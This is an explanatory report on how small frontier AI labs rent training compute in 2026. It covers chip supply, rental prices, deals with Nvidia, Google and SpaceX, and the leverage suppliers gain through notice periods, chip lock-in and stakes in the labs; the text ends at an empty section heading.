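# How small frontier AI labs obtain computing power, and whether their suppliers can set safety conditions

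## What must a lab without data centres buy, and who sells it?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Training a model near the frontier, meaning close to the most capable ones, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, along with the buildings, cooling and electricity to run them. The industry calls the computing power that trains or runs AI models "compute". Google owns a great deal of it, while many newer companies own almost none. A small frontier lab trains, or plans to train, models near the frontier but owns little or no data-centre capacity, so it rents compute. People in the industry often call the newest of these labs "neolabs".

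A lab that rents computing power depends on cloud companies, data-centre owners, chip makers and sometimes direct competitors. People who work on AI safety have noticed this dependence, because a supplier that can delay or withhold compute could in principle make supply depend on how the lab tests its models for dangerous abilities. How realistic that is depends a good deal on what the lab needs and how many companies can provide it.

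### From chip maker to lab

The supply chain starts with the companies that design AI chips. Nvidia designs the leading GPUs (graphics processing units), AMD sells competing ones, and Google designs its own chip, the TPU. Nvidia and AMD outsource manufacturing, mostly to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which also does much of the packaging, the step that mounts a processor and its stacks of memory on a shared base. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

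Server assemblers then build the chips into machines. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public estimate of who holds the world's chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip maker books revenue on delivery to its immediate customer, who may be an assembler, and that installing the finished machines in a data centre can take weeks or months more.

A data-centre owner provides the building, the power connection and the cooling. Ownership is often complicated. A developer or outside investors may own a site jointly with a technology company, through a company set up solely for that purpose, and the computing clusters can serve as collateral for loans.

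The cloud company then links the machines with fast networking, adds software and rents out time on them. The hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. These layers overlap. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds to supply its own customers. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, leases Nvidia chips to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its Grok models.

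A lab without data centres buys time on someone else's cluster. It can pay by the hour, "on demand", or reserve a fixed number of chips for one to five years. Reserved capacity is often take-or-pay, which means the lab owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips.

### Three uses for the same chips

A lab needs compute for three kinds of work, and they place different demands on the hardware.

A training run is the long computation that sets a model's parameters from data. Each chip works on part of the problem and must constantly exchange results with the others, so the run needs one large cluster with very fast links between the chips. Smaller groups of chips spread across many cities would be a poor substitute because the links between them would be slower.

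Before the final training run, researchers test different designs, data and training methods at smaller scale. Each trial may need only a modest cluster, but together the trials use a lot of computing power. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* reported the investor Gavin Baker's argument that these experiments could raise total training bills even if the final run became almost free, and that AI-assisted research would lead teams to run even more of them. Baker was an early investor in Nvidia and has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

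Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. The load follows demand hour by hour, and a lab can split it among many sites. Capacity used for serving is unavailable for training. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article by a Chinese financial news service, Musk was looking to rent outside capacity to serve Grok so that SpaceX could use its Colossus 2 data centre, apart from the part it leases out, only for training.

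Demand for training compute is also uneven. Chip brokers cited in Faisal's *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (2026) say that some AI developers resell rented compute that would otherwise sit idle between runs. One of these developers takes in tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business.

### How much compute a training run takes

The size of a run follows from a short formula:

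operations = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. If 18,000 chips each complete 10^15 useful operations per second, together they complete 1.8 × 10^19 per second. At that rate, they need about 5.6 million seconds, or 64 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

Chips never reach their advertised speed in a real run, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and machines fail. Nvidia's specification for the B200, a chip from its Blackwell generation, gives a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The example's figure of 10^15 therefore assumes that the chips do useful work at about 44 percent of peak. That is slightly optimistic, since Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The older H100 peaks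 at only about 10^15, so at 44 percent of peak a lab would need some 41,000 of them to finish in 64 days.

Chips differ so much that analysts often convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's "H100-equivalent" is a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

A lab can do the same computation with fewer chips over a longer time, so its purchase is better measured in chip-hours. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours, whether the lab uses 18,000 chips for two months or 9,000 for four.

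The number 10^26 matters because it is a compute threshold in law, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong in a stricter class, and the example cluster would pass that threshold in under a week. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the total. It doesn't count experiments on models that a lab abandons, even though the lab rents chips for them too. Legislators like compute thresholds partly because a lab can work out the number before a run begins, but critics dispute how well compute tracks danger.

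### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and roughly three quarters of Google's share is its own TPUs. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia. Nvidia's top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre sales between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

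Epoch AI builds these estimates from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and they leave out smuggled chips. They cover ownership only, so chips that a lab rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic, though far larger than any neolab, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly on Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute.

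Some of the 71 percent is unavailable to small labs. Google also uses its chips to run Search and train its Gemini models, and Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI wrote its notes. Still, Epoch AI finds that the top frontier labs leave a lot of the world's AI compute to other users, though it expects those labs' share could grow much larger within a few years.

### Prices and shortages in 2026

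For most of 2026 small labs faced a sellers' market. SemiAnalysis' spring report *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on GPUs at both hyperscalers and neoclouds and attributed it partly to the money neolabs had raised. Rent on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand capacity had sold out, and customers had booked new Blackwell machines through the third quarter.

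GPU rental prices kept rising. In August the median on-demand price was $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, according to an index of 69 providers reproduced by Akash Network, a compute marketplace. The neocloud Nebius then raised its hourly rates on four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Labs faced these increases while the prices they could charge their own users were falling. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

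List prices were one difficulty, and for much of the year the market for contracts under three years also nearly stopped working. The big labs and hyperscalers could raise money more easily, and they reserved almost all new capacity in contracts of up to five years.

Rents then fell in November. SemiAnalysis data in the 华尔街见闻 article show a 10 percent drop for contracts on the B300 and GB300, the newest Blackwell chips. It was the first monthly decline on record for most contracts. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information, reported a drop of 30 to 40 percent within weeks, but only in multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the smaller one is the better guide to the market as a whole. One buyer, the start-up Featherless AI, got contracts of three to five years at 20 percent below October's average.

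Several sources of supply were becoming available at the same time. Nvidia and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, most of it for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to offer short rentals. A new US export rule had left about 300 megawatts, formerly rented to overseas customers, without tenants. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered at around $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53. Parekh also cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

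Musk said that prices were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networking, and that rents for large, tightly linked clusters were still rising sharply. If so, experiments and serving would get cheaper for a small lab, but the training run would not. Baker said that buyers could not find enough clusters as small as 1,024 GPUs, even at a premium. Neither man is a neutral source, since Musk, for one, rents out large clusters. SemiAnalysis reported that buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, which is enough for the 10^26 run above after a wait of two or three months. Large clusters seem to be available again, though at high prices.

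One successful training run of 28 million chip-hours would cost about $170 million at August's median B200 rate. At SpaceX's late-November rate of $10 to $12 an hour for smaller Blackwell clusters, it would cost roughly $280 million to $330 million. Parekh says Anthropic and Google already pay about that hourly rate. Neither total includes computing power for experiments or for serving users.

Rents reflect physical limits on supply. More finished processors are no use without packaging capacity and memory, and SemiAnalysis found that the spring surge had pushed up memory chip prices as well. Power is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so 18,000 B200s, at around 1,000 watts each, need some 36 megawatts. A supplier must secure the site and grid connection long before it collects any rent. Phillips expects borrowing costs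 and regulatory resistance to AI construction to make capacity even more expensive.

Compute is therefore a candidate chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few sellers that whoever controls it can delay or stop the buyer. A lab can hire researchers almost anywhere and gather data from many places, but a run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 18,000 linked chips for two months, and only a limited number of companies can offer that. Most of those companies depend on Nvidia, which in turn depends on TSMC and three memory makers. Compute is only a candidate, however, because labs have some choice of supplier. Google's TPUs are an alternative to Nvidia's chips, and neoclouds compete with the hyperscalers on price. IntuitionLabs found on-demand rates of $1.99 to $6.79 an hour at neoclouds and marketplaces in September 2026, against $6.88 to $14.24 at the three largest clouds. A lab that one supplier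 turns away can try another, and its chances of finding one were better in December 2026 than in April.

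## How have new labs secured training compute?

New labs have secured compute in five ways. A lab can reserve capacity at a cloud company, take an investment from a chip maker and use its chips, rent from a cloud company that Nvidia has helped finance, rent from a competitor with spare chips, or build its own site. Several of the labs below use more than one of these methods.

Private companies seldom publish their computing contracts, so most of the detail about these deals comes from announcements and leaks. The best-documented terms come from SpaceX, which had to describe its largest computing contracts to investors before it went public in June 2026.

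### Reserving capacity from a cloud company

The simplest route is to rent chips, which can be cheap. In January 2026 Arcee AI, a small American company, released Trinity Large, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. For the main training run, Arcee rented 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips from the compute company Prime Intellect and ran them for about 33 days, or 1.6 million chip-hours. Arcee put the cost of the whole project at about $20 million, including staff, data and smaller models it trained along the way. At August's median B200 price, the chip-hours alone would cost about $10 million.

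Arcee's run was small by frontier standards. It stayed below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 17 times as many chip-hours. Most new labs earn far too little to pay for a frontier run.

### Taking an investment from the chip maker

Nvidia has become one of the main sources of money for new labs. It buys shares in a lab, and the lab uses Nvidia's chips, so some of the cash returns to Nvidia as chip sales, either directly or through a cloud company. Nvidia also keeps the shares. Its gross margin is above 70 percent, so a dollar's worth of chips costs it less than 30 cents to supply. Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia funds part of the sales it reports.

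Thinking Machines Lab has announced the largest compute deal among the new labs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched it in early 2025. Nvidia invested that year and again in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). When announcing the second deal, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) described a multi-year partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, targeted for early 2027. The two companies will also work together on training and serving systems for Nvidia's hardware. They declined to disclose the size of Nvidia's stake, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*. At the time, the lab had about 120 employees and one product, Tinker, which customers use to adapt models to their own needs.

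SemiAnalysis calculates that renting a gigawatt of GB300 chips would cost about $12 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour, which it considers a conservative price. That is about what Thinking Machines was valued at. The lab can't pay that rent itself, so investors, lenders or Nvidia will have to cover most of the cost. The companies have not published how they will split it.

The gigawatt is therefore better understood as a target than a purchase. Nvidia's other big announcements give some reason for caution. In September 2025 it said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but in February 2026 it agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

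Thinking Machines also needed chips before 2027. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) reported that the lab expanded an existing agreement with Google Cloud in April 2026. People familiar with the deal put its value in the "single-digit billions". The lab was among the first customers for a new type of Google machine built on GB300 chips, and in early tests the lab's training and serving ran twice as fast as on older hardware. At $6 per chip-hour, $1 billion, the bottom of the reported range, would rent about 19,000 chips for a year. That would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, with capacity left for experiments.

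Thinking Machines' deal with Google is for ordinary reserved cloud capacity, except that Google, a rival of both Nvidia and Thinking Machines, is renting Nvidia chips to a lab that Nvidia partly owns. As of December 2026, Thinking Machines gets its compute through the Google deal, and the first Vera Rubin systems are not yet due. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who announced the Nvidia partnership with Murati, had meanwhile lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive and got it back after President Trump intervened.

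Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to work only on superintelligence. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that the lab would use its TPU chips. Reuters reported the same month that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both bought shares in the lab.

Nvidia made its larger commitment, to Safe Superintelligence, on 27 July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes a "substantial" investment of undisclosed size, which also gives the lab access to Vera Rubin systems. Safe Superintelligence had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion. It said the money would let it multiply its compute by ten within 12 months, and that its research was now worth scaling.

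Safe Superintelligence has not published the starting figure for its tenfold increase in compute, but its funding puts a rough ceiling on the result. The lab had raised $7 billion in total by late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). If it spent all of that on one year of GB300 rental, it would get about 270,000 chips at $3 an hour each, or about 70,000 at the roughly $11 an hour that SpaceX charges Google. The lab also has to pay salaries and presumably needs money for later years, so the real number is probably well below the ceiling unless it raises more. The 12-month period for the increase ends in July 2027.

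Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence just as the lab was about to expand. The lab had started out on TPUs, made by Nvidia's main rival, Google. Software written for TPUs needs reworking before it runs well on Nvidia's chips, and labs tend to stay with the hardware their engineers know, so the investment gave Nvidia a chance to win a customer that might otherwise have stayed with Google.

### Credit for the clouds that serve start-ups

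In July 2026, Nvidia announced a scheme, working through cloud companies, that is meant to make lenders more willing to finance chips for start-ups. Cloud companies borrow to buy chips, and their lenders want to know who will pay the rent. If the customer is a start-up with little income, even a long lease may not persuade the lender, according to Nvidia's announcement.

Under the scheme, Nvidia helps the cloud company buy the hardware by supporting its credit. The cloud company rents the chips to start-ups, and Nvidia takes a share of the rental income. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as chips in exchange for a share of future revenue, with less to pay upfront. That is true for the cloud company, but Nvidia still collects its standard price for the hardware and receives the revenue share on top, as its reward for taking on some of the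 risk.

One form of credit support is a promise to buy unsold capacity. In an earlier deal, from September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that the neocloud CoreWeave failed to sell to other customers until April 2032, under an order initially valued at $6.3 billion. Such a promise reassures lenders that someone will pay for the chips even if the start-ups don't.

The first two partners in the new scheme are Sharon AI, which is deploying up to 40,000 GB300s, and Firmus, which is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 GPUs. NVIDIA cites Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of demand. These companies mostly run and adapt models for customers, so the scheme wasn't designed mainly for frontier training. A small frontier lab could still benefit, because the scheme creates more large clusters outside the hyperscalers.

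In August Nvidia announced financing platforms with six investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and KKR. The firms are to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* that an independent company raises money, buys the chips and the data centre, leases them to an AI company, and borrows against the rent. Much of the money would come from insurers and pension funds, which need investments that pay out over many years.

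Nvidia says it may provide "residual-value support" for up to 25 percent of a project, which protects lenders if used chips turn out to be worth less than they expected. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls this a price cut in a sense, because Nvidia spends its own profits to make borrowing cheaper for its customers.

NVIDIA says the platforms are designed to answer the complaint of circular financing, because outside investors provide the capital and judge each project for themselves. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley broadly agrees. Thompson worries that those investors include insurers and retirement funds, whose money is supposed to be safe. NVIDIA replies that old chips keep their value, noting that its A100 from 2020 is still in commercial use. But rents on some of its newest chips fell sharply in November 2026, three months after the announcement, and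 a few more months of such declines would test its claim.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America noted that if a tenant stops paying, the owner can rent the same chips to someone else. This helps small labs, because a lender who is confident the chips can be rented again can worry less about the lab. NVIDIA lists "qualified AI labs" among the intended customers of the financing platforms. The platforms are designed to raise $500 billion, but no lab can count on a share of it yet.

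### Renting from a rival

SpaceX's AI business had more chips in the Colossus data centres in Memphis than it was using, and in May 2026 SpaceX began renting the spare ones to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that Meta was also in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic.

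Google's contract with SpaceX has the clearest terms. SpaceX disclosed it on 5 June in a supplement to the registration statement for its share sale, which *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or $30.4 billion over 33 months, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the equipment around them. Google, which has held SpaceX shares since 2015, needed to rent despite all the compute it owns.

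*SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Babu, 2026) describes the terms that protect each side. SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the chips, with a month's grace. After that, Google could leave or accept fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee. From the end of December 2026, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Google keeps all rights in its models and data.

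Reflection AI signed a smaller version of the same deal. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2024 to build open-weight models that could compete with the closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, including $800 million from Nvidia, at a valuation of $8 billion. By June 2026 it was raising more at a valuation of $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026), and had not yet released a frontier model.

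Under its contract with SpaceX, Reflection pays $150 million a month for GB300 chips in Colossus 2 from 1 July 2026 to the end of 2029, after an initial ramp-up period. The total is about $6.3 billion. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* reported that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice once the first three months have passed.

Nvidia sold the chips to SpaceX and also helped fund Reflection, the lab that rents them. Nvidia's $800 million would cover a little over five months of Reflection's rent. A full year costs $1.8 billion, almost everything Reflection raised in October 2025, so the lab has to keep finding new investors or start earning a lot of money.

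Reflection has also promised less than the $6.3 billion. It could give notice no earlier than the beginning of October, and the 90-day notice period would then run to the end of December, so its firm commitment was about six months of rent, or $900 million. Once it can give notice, it is committed at any time to only the next three months, about $450 million.

SpaceX's accounts support this. The Next Web puts the committed revenue from SpaceX's compute contracts at more than $80 billion. But the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter, when it made all three of these deals, included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The most likely explanation is that SpaceX left out most of the rent that its tenants can still cancel.

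Leasing out computing power helped SpaceX nearly triple its AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Its purchase of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, also contributed.

### What $150 million a month buys

Reflection and SpaceX have published the price of their deal but not the number of chips, which can be estimated from Google's contract with SpaceX. Google's fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to about $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.45 an hour, which matches Counterpoint Research's figure. At that price, Reflection's $150 million a month would pay for about 18,000 chips. Dividing the fee by the number of chips is reasonable because Google's fee would have fallen in proportion if SpaceX had delivered fewer.

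This estimate is weakest in assuming that Reflection pays the same price as Google, because Anthropic's contract suggests a much lower one. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic gets roughly 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.30 per GPU-hour. At that price, Reflection would have 39,000 chips.

However, Anthropic rents a lot of old hardware. Its deal includes all of Colossus 1, which held more than 220,000 GPUs in May 2026. Only about 30,000 of these were Blackwell chips, according to Wccftech, and the rest were older H100s and H200s. If Anthropic pays the June median of $2.70 an hour for each of about 190,000 old chips, its remaining 135,000 chips must cost close to $9 an hour each to make up the total. At that rate, Reflection would get about 23,000 chips. If Anthropic pays more for the old chips, its new ones are cheaper and Reflection would get more chips.

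The table gives the range, counting 730 hours in a month.

| Price assumption | Dollars per chip-hour | Chips for $150 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract with SpaceX | 11.45 | 18,000 |
| Anthropic's newer chips, after subtracting the old ones | about 9 | 23,000 |
| B200 cloud prices reported by NVIDIA in August 2026 | 5.30–7.05 | 29,000–39,000 |
| Anthropic's contract, average over all chips | 5.30 | 39,000 |
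| Conservative GB300 rate used by SemiAnalysis | 3.00 | 68,000 |

The bottom row is very unlikely, because Reflection wanted its chips within days of signing, and SemiAnalysis finds that large clusters available at short notice cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, about four times the ordinary rate. At the $10 to $12 an hour that SpaceX was asking for smaller Blackwell clusters in late November, Reflection would have got 17,000 to 21,000 chips. The best estimate is therefore about 18,000 to 23,000 chips, though a generous discount could have raised the number towards 40,000.

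Even the low estimate of 18,000 chips makes Reflection a serious contender. By the formula in the previous section, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months if they did nothing else, at a rental cost of about $315 million. Reflection's cluster would draw roughly 33 megawatts, based on the figures for Colossus 2 that Epoch AI quotes from SpaceX's filing (more than 400 megawatts for at least 220,000 GB300s). Thinking Machines plans to use a gigawatt, about thirty times as much.

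### Building a site

Some labs have tried to own their computing hardware. Mistral, the leading French lab, is the clearest example among the smaller ones. In March 2026 it announced $830 million in bank loans to buy 13,800 GB300 chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which it planned to open by mid-2026. It has also announced a site in Sweden. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is also a shareholder in Mistral.

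The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. At the rate Google pays SpaceX, rent would reach that amount in about seven months, while at $3 an hour it would take more than two years. Mistral also pays for space, electricity, staff and interest, so it would break even later than that. Buying makes sense for a lab that expects high rents and can keep its chips busy for years. The lab also needs banks that will lend to it, and Mistral has paying customers among European companies and governments, which most new labs lack.

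In October 2025 Poolside, which makes AI models for writing software, announced a far larger plan called Project Horizon, a 2-gigawatt campus in West Texas with its own natural gas supply. CoreWeave was to lease the first 250 megawatts and, from December 2025, rent Poolside a cluster of more than 40,000 GB300s. The plan made Poolside both CoreWeave's landlord and its customer. Only the cluster rental offered Poolside compute soon. A lab of its size can't finance 2 gigawatts without tenants and lenders who stay for the whole project.

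One new lab, xAI, built at frontier scale by turning an existing factory into its first Colossus cluster in 122 days in 2024. But it had Musk's money, and xAI became very expensive. The AI business lost about $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

### The deals compared

The table lists each deal as it stood in December 2026, or as the companies announced it if nothing has been disclosed since. Google is included for comparison. "Stake" means shares in the lab held by the supplier or the chip maker.

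| Lab | Supplier | Size | Price | Form of payment | Stake | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee | Prime Intellect | 2,048 B300s for about 33 days | Part of a $20 million project | Short rental | None known | Run finished |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia | At least 1 GW of Vera Rubin, from early 2027 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nvidia, "significant" | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines | Google Cloud | GB300 machines, number undisclosed | "Single-digit billions" | Cloud contract | None known for Google | Undisclosed |
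| Safe Superintelligence | Google Cloud | TPUs, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Cloud contract | Alphabet, as reported in 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nvidia | Ten times its earlier compute by July 2027 | Undisclosed | Nvidia buys shares; terms for the chips undisclosed | Nvidia, "substantial" | Undisclosed |
| Reflection | SpaceX | About 18,000–23,000 GB300s (estimate) | $150 million a month to end of 2029 | Monthly rent | Nvidia, $800 million; none known for SpaceX | 90 days' notice by either side, since October 2026 |
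| Google | SpaceX | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | $920 million a month to June 2029 | Monthly rent, lower if SpaceX delivers fewer chips | None; Google holds SpaceX shares | 90 days' notice by either side, after 31 December 2026 |
| Mistral | Nvidia (own cluster) | 13,800 GB300s | $830 million | Bank loans | Nvidia, size undisclosed | Must repay the loans |
| Poolside | CoreWeave, and a planned site of its own | More than 40,000 GB300s; 2 GW planned | Undisclosed | Rental; site financing undisclosed | Nvidia, size undisclosed | Undisclosed |

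## What power do suppliers gain over a lab?

A supplier has power over a lab when losing the supplier would hurt the lab more than losing the lab would hurt the supplier. The difference depends on how fast the supplier can leave, whether anyone else has spare chips, how much work it would take to move, and how much the lab already owes. Some suppliers also own shares in the lab or have a right to buy the lab.

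### Ninety days' notice

Anthropic, Google and Reflection all rent from SpaceX under contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Suppose a lab rents 18,000 chips and needs 64 days for a run of 10^26 operations. Even if the supplier gives notice on the first day of the run, the lab keeps the chips long enough to finish, so the supplier can't stop the run without breaking the contract.

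A run three times as large takes 193 days on the same cluster. If the supplier gives notice on day 30, the lab loses its chips on day 120, with the run 62 percent complete. Until day 103, the lab can't be sure it will finish the run. Notice can only cut off runs that last longer than 90 days, but a lab that finishes a shorter run may still have no chips to serve the new model on.

A lab that loses its cluster keeps its work. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other numbers they need to resume training, and they can load it on another cluster of similar chips. The damage depends on how soon the lab finds one. During the 2026 shortage, a lab that got notice on 1 April would have lost its cluster at the end of June and might have waited until October for another. By early December the wait was roughly as long as the notice period. Building a site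 would take far too long. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended registration statement for its share sale, gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data centre.

In practice, a supplier's right to end a lease on notice is mostly useful for bargaining, since the supplier can ask for more rent whenever computing power becomes scarcer. SpaceX also says it wants this right because it may need the capacity back for its own projects. It trains Grok in the same data centres, so its tenants compete with its own researchers for chips. Musk has also publicly attached a condition to Anthropic's lease, and the right would let SpaceX act on that condition without proving that Anthropic broke the contract.

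Anthropic could probably cope with losing its SpaceX chips. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic uses them mainly to serve Claude subscribers, so losing them would mean slower service or tighter usage limits while it moved the load elsewhere. A small lab in the middle of a long training run would find the loss harder to handle. Reflection pays SpaceX about $450 million a quarter in rent, or 6 percent of what SpaceX's AI business took in during the third quarter of 2026, so losing that income would have little effect on SpaceX.

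### Large customers come first

When chips are scarce, suppliers can choose their customers. Neoclouds favor customers whose contracts satisfy the neoclouds' lenders, and lenders much prefer a six-year commitment from a large lab to a one-year contract with a start-up.

Anthropic's deals in the summer of 2026 show how quickly one customer can take up the neoclouds' capacity. *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report, describes a six-year, $35 billion deal with Lambda and a similar $45 billion deal with Nscale for capacity in West Virginia. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a third contract, worth $10 billion over six years, with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched.

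The three contracts total $15 billion a year. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent about 570,000 chips, or more than thirty clusters of 18,000. It is about eight times what Reflection pays SpaceX.

Contracts like Anthropic's help to finance sites that are still under construction, as Lambda's was, so they don't only take chips away from smaller labs. But parts and power were in short supply, and a data centre built for Anthropic probably delayed one that someone else could have used.

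Nvidia also has a say in who gets computing power. In the Lambda deal, Nvidia will lease the data centre from its developer, Hut 8, and Lambda will pay Nvidia for access. Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and its customer, Anthropic, and presumably sells the chips too.

At a meeting in Berlin in October, Jensen Huang told neocloud executives to make their customers pay upfront, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026). People who heard him recalled him adding, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" Nick Patience, an analyst at the same conference, heard him argue that if one site runs late, Nvidia ships the chips elsewhere.

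Paying upfront is especially hard for small labs. A cluster of 18,000 chips at $6 per chip per hour costs about $950 million a year, and a lab that raises money in rounds may not have that much until its next round.

### The cost of changing chips

A lab that wants to leave a supplier may have to rewrite its software. Engineers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which turns each mathematical step into instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia's chips, the framework does this through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and labs add their own CUDA code to speed up the slowest steps. That custom code doesn't run on Google's TPUs, which use a compiler called XLA, or on Amazon's Trainium chips, which use a software kit called Neuron.

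The engineers must also redo how they split the model among the chips. In Nvidia's largest racks, any of 72 GPUs can exchange data directly with any other. Google wires its TPUs into a three-dimensional grid, where each chip links directly only to its neighbours. A split that works well on one system can leave chips idle on the other.

The lab then has to test the model, because small differences in how chips round numbers, or errors in a compiler, can make it worse without any obvious failure. Anthropic, which serves Claude on all three kinds of chip, said in September 2025 that a fault in the TPU compiler had degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic can afford specialists for each kind, but the same work would take up a much larger share of the staff at a lab the size of Thinking Machines, which had about 120 employees in March 2026.

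A lab must keep paying rent on the chips while it adapts its code to them. If the rent is $150 million a month and the work takes two months, the lab would spend $300 million on chips it can't fully use, unless it does most of the work on a small test cluster first.

Moving between two clouds that both rent out Nvidia chips is much easier than changing chip type, although networks differ and the lab may have to pay to take its data out. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that such fees, along with technical barriers, discourage customers from switching clouds. Because changing chip type is harder still, Nvidia has a stronger hold on a small frontier lab than any single cloud company that rents out its chips. Joe Kaiser, an AI infrastructure investor interviewed in Gioino (2026), *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*, expects Nvidia to continue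 to dominate AI training for at least two or three years because leaving CUDA is so difficult.

Nvidia can also obtain exclusivity in return for a financial guarantee. In August 2026 it announced a $105 billion guarantee for a data-centre campus that OpenAI is to use in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). OpenAI can still use other chips elsewhere, but a small lab with only one cluster could not if it made the same promise.

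### Rent that falls due anyway

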